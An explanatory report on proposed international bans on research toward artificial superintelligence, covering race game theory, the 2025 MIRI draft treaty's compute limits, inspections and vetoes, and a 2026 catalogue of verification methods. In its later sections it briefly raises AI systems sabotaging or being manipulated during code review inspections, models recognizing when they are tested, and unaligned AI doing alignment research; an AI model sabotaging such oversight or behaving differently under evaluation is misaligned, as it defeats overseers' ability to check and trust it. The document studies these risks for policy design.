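# International bans on research steps toward artificial superintelligence: verification, sanctions and lasting cooperation

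## What a ban on research steps would forbid, and what keeping it depends on

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several AI companies say they intend to. Many researchers fear that people would be unable to control it, which could lead to human extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

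Much of the debate about prohibiting artificial superintelligence (ASI) is about whether states should ban particular kinds of research that lead towards it, rather than the more obvious option of banning the finished system. Such a research ban would apply everywhere until someone had shown that it was safe to continue. Whether states kept to it would depend partly on inspection and punishment, and partly on how much they wanted to break it in the first place.

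### Compute, algorithms and data

Developers make AI systems more capable by improving three inputs. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithms are the training methods and the model's design. Data is the material the model learns from. The inputs can substitute for one another, so with a better algorithm or better data, developers reach the same capability using less compute.

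*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a durable halt has to cover all three inputs, because progress in one would otherwise make up for limits on another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen about threefold a year. If that trend continued, a fixed cap on compute would within two years allow models with capabilities that had required nine times as much compute when the parties signed.

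### An outcome, a quantity or a research step

A treaty can forbid the creation of ASI itself. This rule is the easiest to write and the hardest to check. Scher and colleagues define ASI for legal purposes as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability too dangerous to establish by experiment. Nobody knows how far current work is from that threshold, so a government acting in good faith could cross it without realizing it was close.

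A treaty can instead limit a quantity, such as the number of operations in a training run. This gives inspectors something to measure, because large runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the buildings that house them draw a lot of power. The weakness, as just described, is that the limit stays fixed while the methods improve.

A treaty can instead forbid a research step, meaning a particular kind of work that the treaty names. The reasons for naming a step can be very different, as three examples show.

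- **Training methods that sharply cut the need for compute.** The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives a sense of scale. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, it reduced the operations required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress from one idea.
- **Decentralised training**, which spreads a single training run over many small groups of chips in different places. The resulting model may be no better than one trained in a single building. The trouble is that inspectors who watch only the large buildings would miss it, so the purpose of this prohibition is to protect the others.
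- **AI systems that design and train their own successors** with little or no human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. This is the step that some of the political calls of 2026 single out. At present the people able to push the frontier number perhaps in the thousands or tens of thousands, and a verifier can hope to keep track of them. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, a covert project needs only chips.

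Such work is usually called restricted research, meaning research that an agreement either bans or allows only under monitoring. The category's boundaries are unclear, since a method for training a medical model may also improve a general one. Restricted research is also much harder to detect than a big data centre. Scher reports a finding by his colleague Peter Barnett that about half the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Researchers do need larger experiments to learn whether an idea still works at scale, and those are easier to spot. Still, while a ban on research steps closes the gap left by a compute cap, it requires inspectors to look for small-scale work.

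### What "until" adds

The signatories of the October 2025 statement asked for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A government ordinarily has to show that a line of research does harm before stopping it, but this ban would stay in place until those who want to proceed had shown that it is safe.

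The treaty therefore needs a lifting condition, a test that must be met before the ban ends. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring, among other things, a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) with years of demonstrated success, and a globally monitored project to eventually build superintelligence. These requirements can't be reduced to a number, so somebody has to judge whether they have been met, and the judges will probably include states that would benefit from an early end. If the test is vague, an impatient party can declare that it has been met. But if nobody can meet it, the ban is effectively permanent, and parties that agreed to a temporary one have a grievance. The evidence may also be incomplete, because the worst control problems may appear only in systems more capable than the ban allows anyone to build.

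The limit could instead be relaxed gradually. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two rival firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research advances. Firms that "pace" raise their capabilities only as fast as the threshold rises. This replaces one large decision about lifting the limit with a series of small ones, though somebody still has to determine where the threshold is.

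### When cheating pays

Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. A simple model shows how it works together with punishment.

Suppose a government is considering a forbidden project in secret. Success would be worth G to it. The other parties catch the project with probability p, and when they do, they stop it, so the government loses the prize and pays a penalty S on top. On average, cheating brings in (1 − p)G − pS. That is a loss, and a calculating government stays honest, when

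S > G(1 − p)/p.

Let the prize, G, be 100. The numbers in this section are illustrative; nobody has measured these quantities, and the units are arbitrary. If the chance of detection, p, is 0.4, the penalty has to exceed 150. If p is 0.9, anything above about 11 is enough. People who favour racing to ASI often describe the prize as lasting military dominance, and it is difficult to think of a sanction that would hurt a great power one and a half times as much as such dominance would benefit it. When the prize is that large, heavier penalties probably cannot deter violations, but better detection can.

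The inequality applies only if the parties catch the project before it succeeds. If they find out afterward, the penalty has to cancel the whole gain, and the condition becomes S > G/p. At p = 0.9, the required penalty rises from about 11 to about 111. Even that penalty may be impossible to impose on a state that has ASI.

So a lot depends on breakout time, the time a state needs to reach the forbidden result once it decides to break or leave the agreement. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each year of finding a secret project. Over two years their chance is 36%, and deterrence requires a penalty of about 178. Over ten years it is 89%, and a penalty of 12 is enough. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the world had scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them. They propose keeping the chips in place under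 monitoring, in which case they think it would need far less time. A ban on research steps also affects breakout time, because every method that saves compute shortens it for any state that learns of the method.

A secret project has to recruit people, who would make the same calculation as governments, and for them S could be a prison sentence. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate seems more plausible for researchers acting on their own than for those whose government has asked them to break the rule and promised to protect them.

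### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

So far G has been a fixed prize, but with ASI it depends on what a government believes about the danger. If success is still worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and the government puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the project is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. The government then does not want to cheat, so no penalty is needed.

That is true only if everyone else holds back too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States also sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own ASI, but believes that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally bad. The United States therefore builds because its expectation about China has changed, even though the danger of losing control is as great as before.

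Game theorists distinguish two situations here. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it is sure the others will also hold back, and prefers to race if it is not. The name comes from hunters who can bring down a stag only together but may each be tempted to go after a rabbit instead.

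The same pair of states can be in either situation, depending on how dangerous they think ASI is. The table below extends the worked example with assumptions close to those of a 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. It assumes that a state loses 100 if a rival with a safe system finishes first, that two racers have equal chances of winning, and that whether there is a catastrophe depends on the winner's system.

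| Payoff to one state | Believed chance of catastrophe: 2% | Believed chance of catastrophe: 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 78 | −10 |
| Both race | −20 | −100 |
| Only the rival races | −118 | −190 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 2%, a state does better to race whether its rival races or holds back, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, it does best to match its rival, as in a stag hunt. The threshold in this example is about 9%, but it depends on the stakes. It falls to 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and rises to 50% if catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI outperforms humans at everything. Expert estimates therefore fall on both sides of the 9% threshold, and heads of government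 may not share them.

The older literature is more pessimistic. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that can each gain speed by skimping on safety, and finds the Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing course alone. In one version, no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, precautions affect who wins as much as skill does, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster at equilibrium is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, the risk falls to zero. However, the model makes a strong assumption that disaster is the worst possible outcome and that bitter enemies consider losing equally bad, so they cannot fear anything more than defeat.

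Later authors dropped or changed that assumption and found a stag hunt. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thought in most work. They find a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from speeding up alone exceeds the shared harm from the added danger, and a stag hunt when the harm is greater. In their model, though, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however great the harm, because one racer is enough to expose everyone to the danger.

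Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that each racer adds to the danger, and they get a more hopeful result. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racer wins, their formulas give a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause only if the other does, once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above roughly 8.9 times, each side pauses even if the other races. But if the rivals are unequal, the leader can end up pausing while the laggard races to overtake.

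In a stag hunt, verification serves more to reassure than to deter, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that it could work even if it is far from perfect. Whether that holds depends on how far past the switching point the parties are. In the table, a state that believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival is doing the same. If it believes the chance is 20%, 40% confidence is enough. States barely frightened enough to want a ban would therefore need very good verification to keep it.

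Parties to a ban need to see whether their rivals have stopped, which is different from knowing how capable those rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues found that racing teams took more risks when they knew how capable they and their rivals were. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can respond to each other over time, restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a lead before others react. The two results are compatible, because a party that knows a rival is close behind has reason to hurry unless it can also see that the rival has stopped.

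## The 2025 draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The most detailed text for such a treaty is the draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that believes building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In July 2026 they also published the draft in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

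The draft has fifteen articles, with notes that explain the reasoning and cite similar provisions in older treaties. It presents most of its numbers as best guesses, which negotiators would revise. The United States and China would sign first and govern the agreement together, and other countries would join later.

### Why the compute limits need a research ban

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers may train a model only with approval and under monitoring, and below 10^22 they need no permission. A lower limit of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models, since many of them are freely available and cannot be recalled. These limits are strict, given that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit by mid-2025.

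Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a site open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly so that a hidden cluster would be too slow to be much use. By their calculation, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

That holds only while training methods stay as they are. If compute needs kept falling threefold a year, two years from now the same 16 chips could do in 81 days what takes them two years today.

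*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft treaty, also put the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. It defines "algorithmic improvement" but does not restrict it. Instead, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the ceiling, on the understanding that it would have to come down as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, holding capabilities level would mean lowering the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP in a little over six years, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

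Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for doing it here. First, if methods keep improving, the limit on compute has to keep falling, and ordinary consumer computers eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues would not want anyone to monitor those even if it were possible. Second, progress sometimes comes in jumps. Steady improvement gives the parties plenty of warning that the limits are failing, but a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer might give them hardly any. Third, an approach other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks that today's models rely on) might start to work. It would probably need far less compute, so limits on chips would do little to stop it.

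The argument about steady improvement is the strongest because it assumes only that an existing trend will continue. A new approach is more speculative, and a ban would be hardest to enforce against it, since a few people with ordinary hardware might be able to do the work.

### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII applies to research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". It names four kinds:

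1. better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
2. methods that spread training over many places so that someone could develop ASI outside the monitored sites, or that are designed to get around the compute limits;
3. advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

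The list includes chip research because it would make inspections harder. More efficient chips draw less power for the same work, which makes a data center easier to hide. Chips can be tracked because the industry depends on a handful of factories, and new ways of making chips could end that dependence.

An office called Research Controls would sort all of this work into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and open it to the office for review. Prohibited research would have to stop, and governments could not fund, teach, publish or host it. The draft forbids many kinds of help so that people cannot escape the ban by dividing the work between countries. In an example from Scher and colleagues, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and all three governments would be responsible for stopping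 it.

Research on AI for a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, is exempt as long as it does not advance general capabilities. Some projects, for instance in medical technology, could get permission to exceed the compute ceiling. But it is hard to know in advance whether a method will stay useful for only one application. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, that telling benign from dangerous AI work would be a challenge.

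The wording also fits some of the reasons for the ban better than others. Steady yearly progress presumably comes from many small improvements, few of which would count as significant or dramatic by themselves. The first category would cover another advance as important as the transformer but might miss most of these smaller ones. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, which is much broader than the article's text.

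MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the broader wording. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind the most capable models, along with all research into AI other than machine learning, and its article on research has no exemption for applications. That rule would be easier for officials to apply because they would not have to decide what counts as dramatic, but it would also stop a great deal of harmless work.

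Neither text lists using AI systems to do AI research as a separate restricted activity. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains a system that can automate AI research. In August 2025 they judged that running the models of the time would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, but models have improved a good deal since. They say that once such systems exist, the parties would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would require more invasive monitoring.

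### Who may redraw the lines

The draft lets officials change these categories without renegotiating the treaty. Research Controls, a body to which every party sends a representative, interprets the categories' boundaries and can modify them. In an emergency, the director-general, who heads the agreement's technical body, can change them immediately. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree.

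If an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the director-general could forbid further work on the method for a month. Extending the ban beyond that would require the consent of the United States, which would be giving up an advantage that only it had. The Council would therefore probably agree most easily to ban methods in which neither member is ahead.

The procedure also appears to contain a drafting error. Under Article VIII, officials may revise its categories using the rules in Article III, but Article III's clause on ordinary changes to definitions does not list Article VIII among the articles it covers. The same clause in the companion draft does.

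### How the parties would find and punish violations

Chip monitoring helps enforce the research ban. Before anyone can start a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve it in writing. They have access to the code and check that it uses only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had been doing restricted research.

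Much of the research needs little hardware, often less than eight H100s, and the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. At that scale, the parties would have to keep track of the people doing the research. Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organizations. Each country would also need an agency that can impose penalties. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them.

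A party that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection, which the United States and China must both approve. The accused country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and in the meantime officials from other parties may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Twenty-four hours is too little time to empty a large data center unnoticed, but enough to delete the files in a small laboratory. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

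If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centers. Force is a last resort, and except in emergencies a state must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also keep its action proportionate, publish its reasons and stop when the threat is over. Any party with credible evidence may act without the Council's permission, but the Council reviews the action afterward. The other parties promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression.

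Scher and colleagues note that treaties usually leave such threats unspoken. Their draft makes the threats explicit because they think deterrence works better when governments know what to expect, and because written conditions may prevent some misuse.

### When the suspect has a veto

The procedures work best against a country other than the two leading powers. If a project elsewhere alarms both the United States and China, they can inspect it, cut off its supply of chips and, if necessary, attack it. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, has presented the agreement as a defensive coalition of former rivals. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could restrain even countries that never join.

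Member countries outside the Council could only make recommendations, and amendments would take effect for every member once the Council agreed. In return for joining, these countries would get supervised access to AI chips, which the agreement would largely deny to non-members. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

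The design is under much more strain when the suspect is one of the two governments on the Council.

| Step | Suspect is another country | Suspect is the United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for an explanation | Any party can make it | Any party can make it |
| Approval of a monitored training run | Either power can refuse | The other power can refuse |
| Challenge inspection | Both powers must agree | The suspect can block it |
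| Finding of a violation | Both powers must agree | The suspect can block it |
| Cyber or military action | Any party can act without a vote | Any party can act without a vote |

Because of the veto, disagreement between the two governments stops a training run at a declared data center, but it also stops an inspection of a suspected secret site. The draft does not suspend an accused government's vote, so that government can block an inspection of its own suspected site.

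The draft has the United States and China each run its own verification effort, based on its intelligence services, because Scher and colleagues do not expect either to rely on the Council alone. The technical body must give both governments everything it learns, and all parties promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or hide things from them. Under these terms, China could not block American monitoring, and the United States could act on its findings without a vote.

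This probably fixes most of the problem for a large illegal training run. According to the paper, intelligence services can find data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but detection is uncertain at 1,000 and would likely become quite difficult below 100. Restricted research fits easily into clusters of fewer than 100. The paper also acknowledges that a state may be unable to see what its rival does inside military facilities.

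The remaining option is informants. The draft protects whistleblowers from retaliation and has the parties offer asylum to them and their families, which could matter a good deal if people in a secret project were afraid of ASI. Interviews look less promising because the draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, and few people would reveal a state secret in front of an official from their own government.

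A blocked inspection would also weaken trust between the two powers. Take the state in the stag-hunt example that had to be more than 90% sure of its rival's restraint, and suppose, for illustration, that it starts out 95% sure. Suppose also that a cheating government would always veto an inspection, while an honest one would veto one in five to protect military secrets. After a veto, the state's confidence would fall to 79%, below the 90% it needs, so it would have reason to resume its own work even though its rival was probably honest.

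The draft is weaker on punishment than on detection. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to believe that either would tolerate an attack on its data centers because it had signed a promise to do so. The draft's examples of military enforcement are Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers in such an agreement would face only minor material pressure to comply, and that breaking it would mainly damage their reputation.

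Scher and colleagues mention one of two possible fixes but do not adopt it. The two governments would install switches in each other's clusters that could permanently shut down the chips. Either government could then respond to a violation without a vote or bombing, but only against chips whose location it already knew.

The other is to abolish the veto. In the companion draft, a council of 15 countries approves inspections by majority vote. Its members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. With all 15 voting, an accused power would need seven others on its side to block an inspection. It could still refuse to admit inspectors, but that would openly break the treaty, whereas the November draft would give it the right to veto the inspection.

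That seems the better rule for exposing violations, but it would be hard to get the two most important countries to agree to it, since each could then be outvoted on access to its own military sites. Scher and colleagues argue that their small Council reflects who holds power over AI and can react quickly. Another advantage is that neither government can loosen the limits without the other.

### Leaving the agreement

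The agreement has no end date. A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a formula that several arms treaties use. During those months, it must hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. This requirement goes beyond anything the drafters found in earlier treaties. After withdrawing, the state is still exposed to protective actions if it works toward ASI.

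A government that wanted to leave in order to build ASI would defeat its purpose by obeying this clause. It would do better to keep its chips and risk a response from the other members, or to stay in the agreement and cheat. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to leaving are difficult to enforce. They cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions.

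Finke would require four months' notice for withdrawal instead of a year, and warns that an agreement which leaves governments too little freedom makes violations more likely. The four months come from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and begins building a data center for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members bound for a full year might be overtaken. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. The choice of notice period therefore depends on whether the greater danger is a country outside the agreement or a member that wants to leave it. If the main worry is that the United States or China will leave, four months gives the other a third as much time to respond as a year would.

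### Ending the ban

None of the fifteen articles sets a condition for lifting the ban. It would end when the United States and China agreed to amend the agreement. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions: a proven record in alignment research, an established consensus that methods for aligning ASI work, a globally monitored project to build ASI, and strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI. Leaders could add other requirements, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power.

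The omission has precedent. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Finke recommends a five-year term for an AI agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

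A disagreement between the two powers would leave the ban in place under the MIRI draft but could end the agreement under Finke's plan. Anyone who thinks ASI is likely to be catastrophic has good reason to prefer the MIRI draft's rule, although governments may be more willing to sign Finke's. Finke also notes that fixed terms have a weakness, because developers who expect the limits to expire can use the time to prepare to race.

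Scher and colleagues agree that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially. But they object that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power would take years to deal with even if alignment proved easy. They prefer to plan for a long halt that leaders could later cut short.

A short pause might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, but the paper gives reasons to doubt this. The first systems with human-level abilities might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and building better ones would add to the danger. People would also have to rely on work by systems that might not be aligned themselves. These reasons don't prove that automated research would fail, and the paper claims only that nobody should be very confident it would succeed. The uncertainty is a reason to make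 a ban easy to extend, but it does not show that the ban has to last for decades.

### Misuse, and the route to adoption

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the regime they propose would be useful to an authoritarian government, because it concentrates chips in known places, inspects training runs and keeps track of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company builds an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They also propose safeguards, including narrowly defined powers and transparency. The companion draft called for monitoring researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment, but the November text omits their whereabouts.

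The paper's answer depends on a comparison that is persuasive only if someone is likely to build ASI soon. Anyone who doubts that would see the agreement as accepting surveillance of scientists in return for protection from something that may never happen.

The authors do not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. They sketch a route in six stages, which they present as hypothetical:

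1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and start tracking chips and AI research.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of major training runs.
3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to check them.
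4. The agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on alignment and the other problems that stand in the way of safe development.
6. It builds superintelligence safely.

The research ban begins only at the fourth stage. Research continues until then, and the parties cannot undo what people learn from it. Inspections would also take time to become effective. Article V gives governments 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit, but the authors' timetable allows two years to find those with between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, which are large enough for a good deal of research.

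Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They also admit that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections could expose sensitive information. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, responds that governments often lack the will for a policy until they suddenly gain it, and suggests that a crisis or a surge of public support might cause this. That has happened with other policies, but a treaty signed after a scare also has to last once people are less afraid.

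The authors think the agreement might fail even with both powers committed, either because some countries stay outside it or because a member runs a secret project. Leaders who suspected such a project would have to choose between holding back while a rival might be close to ASI and abandoning the agreement to build ASI themselves.

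## How a research ban could be verified: the 28 methods catalogued in 2026

Whether leaders ever face that choice depends on how well governments can monitor each other's researchers. In his August 2025 talk, Scher said that checking a ban on research "looks pretty hard" and called it a weak point of MIRI's plan. He followed up in June 2026 with *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which catalogs 28 methods governments could use to detect banned research but takes no position on which research a treaty should forbid. Scher remains uncertain how easy detection would be.

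### Three kinds of violator

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with excellent security and data centers unknown to inspectors. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek is highly skilled, but inspectors know where to find it and it mostly obeys the law. Academics with few resources might continue the banned research out of conviction, but Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach to AI.

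Inspectors can visit a known company, but they have trouble telling forbidden work from permitted work there. A secret government project is hard to detect in the first place. Rogue academics may reveal themselves, since people who break a rule on principle sometimes publish what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks inspectors could do the same for AI.

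The catalog sorts its methods by what they target.

| Target | Number of methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance review of research plans and papers |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of what people ask AI models to do |
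| Spread of dangerous models and know-how | 3 | Preventing the development or theft of AI that can do AI research |

Five of the 28 methods would not count as verification in the usual sense: the three measures against proliferation, training for researchers, and public warnings from leaders that joining a secret project is a serious offense even under orders. Scher includes them because they would still give one government more reason to believe that another is complying. Many of the other methods come from existing practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher would put similar auditors inside AI companies.

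### Finding a secret project through its staff

Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional spying to work best against secret projects. An insider can reveal a project however few chips it uses. The draft agreement already offers whistleblowers asylum, and Scher would add financial rewards. His model is a program at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A government with a secret AI project is unlikely to pay a fine that informants could share, so the other parties to the agreement would probably have to fund the rewards.

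*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rated intelligence from human sources as highly feasible within a year. As a precedent, defectors helped expose the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program. But whistleblowing fails if everyone who knows about a project is loyal to it or too frightened to talk.

Interviews might catch people who don't want to confess. Inspectors would ask researchers what they have worked on since the ban began and look for inconsistent answers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Governments could begin interviews without much preparation. However, inspectors can only interview people they think to question, and some people lie well.

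Scher lists polygraphs among the 28 methods, while noting that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening, and suggests sponsoring research into lie detection. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the policy institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) decline to recommend such research because governments could abuse the results. Their position seems wiser because the treaty would already have governments keeping track of thousands of scientists.

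A search can turn up evidence that nobody would volunteer. Because research is difficult, researchers tend to write down their ideas and experiments, leaving files that a search could find. Scher proposes international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country had agreed to appoint. The closest precedent is the challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can request one at short notice, at any site in another member country. The host has no right to refuse, but no member has ever made such a request.

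Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. If an international judge issued search warrants instead, the suspected country would no longer make that decision. Search warrants require no new technology, but governments would have to let an international body search their laboratories' computers, and the inspectors would need to know where to search.

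Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence are three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. Based on the literature and 18 interviews with experts, they judge that all three have precedents and need relatively little preparation, but that nobody knows how well they would work. That depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Published credits give some idea of how many people it takes to build a leading model. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 85 of them core contributors. Meta named 529 for Llama 3, 222 of them core, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, 712 of them core. The companies count differently, and their lists probably leave out others who might notice a violation, such as the workers who build and maintain data centers.

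Inspectors would have to watch a larger group than this, because they would not know in advance who might join a secret project. Scher cites estimates from thousands of people, counting technical staff at the leading AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone employed by an AI chip company. His overall estimate is tens of thousands. Two large intelligence services could monitor that many people, though few governments have ever watched so many scientists in other countries.

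The more members a secret project has, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. If each member independently had a 1% chance per year of doing so, the chance that at least one did in a given year would be 94% with 287 members and 26% with 30. A state would choose its people carefully, so the real chances are probably lower, but they would still depend heavily on the number of members.

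Scher's speculative guess is that criminal penalties would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold saving in compute, which has historically taken about a year, would take ten years at 10% of the effort and a hundred years at 1%. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. AI systems, which the threat of prison does not deter, might also do the work of the people who left.

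### Watching the known companies

For companies that have declared themselves to inspectors, Scher ranks automated code review first. An AI system would screen all of a company's research and production code, and perhaps its experiment logs and documents. It would report only findings relevant to compliance, such as a new training algorithm, so that the company could keep its other secrets. Inspectors could adapt some of the AI tools that programmers already use to look for bugs and security flaws.

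Inspectors would still have to be sure that the right review takes place every time it should, and that the AI system doing it is competent, hard to manipulate and not inclined to sabotage the inspection. Even then, the review would miss any code written outside the company. It would also be hard to decide which research is restricted, because recognizing that a method is new is easier than predicting whether it will make general-purpose AI more capable.

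Inspectors could check the results of code review by testing the company's finished models. If the limits on compute and research are holding, models should stop improving, so an unexplained improvement would suggest that somebody has broken a rule. Scher regards such a result as grounds for further investigation, not proof. Researchers cannot reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model's abilities, and models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.

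### Checking what declared chips are doing

Scher's preferred check on declared chips is to review training runs for unfamiliar methods, which the draft agreement already requires for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Scher's paper explains why these reviews would also help against secret projects. A small hidden team might discover a better training method on its own chips, but it would need far more computing power to build a leading model with it. If the agreement is working, almost all large clusters are monitored, so the team would risk exposure when it tried to use its discovery on one of them.

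This check fails against a state that can do both the research and the training in a large secret data center. Scher gives no precedent for the check, and lists checks on chip use among the verification methods that still need substantial technical work. Inspectors would also need a record of the AI methods that existed when the ban began, and many of those are trade secrets. Unless the companies disclosed them to somebody, inspectors could not tell a forbidden new method from an old one that its developer had never published.

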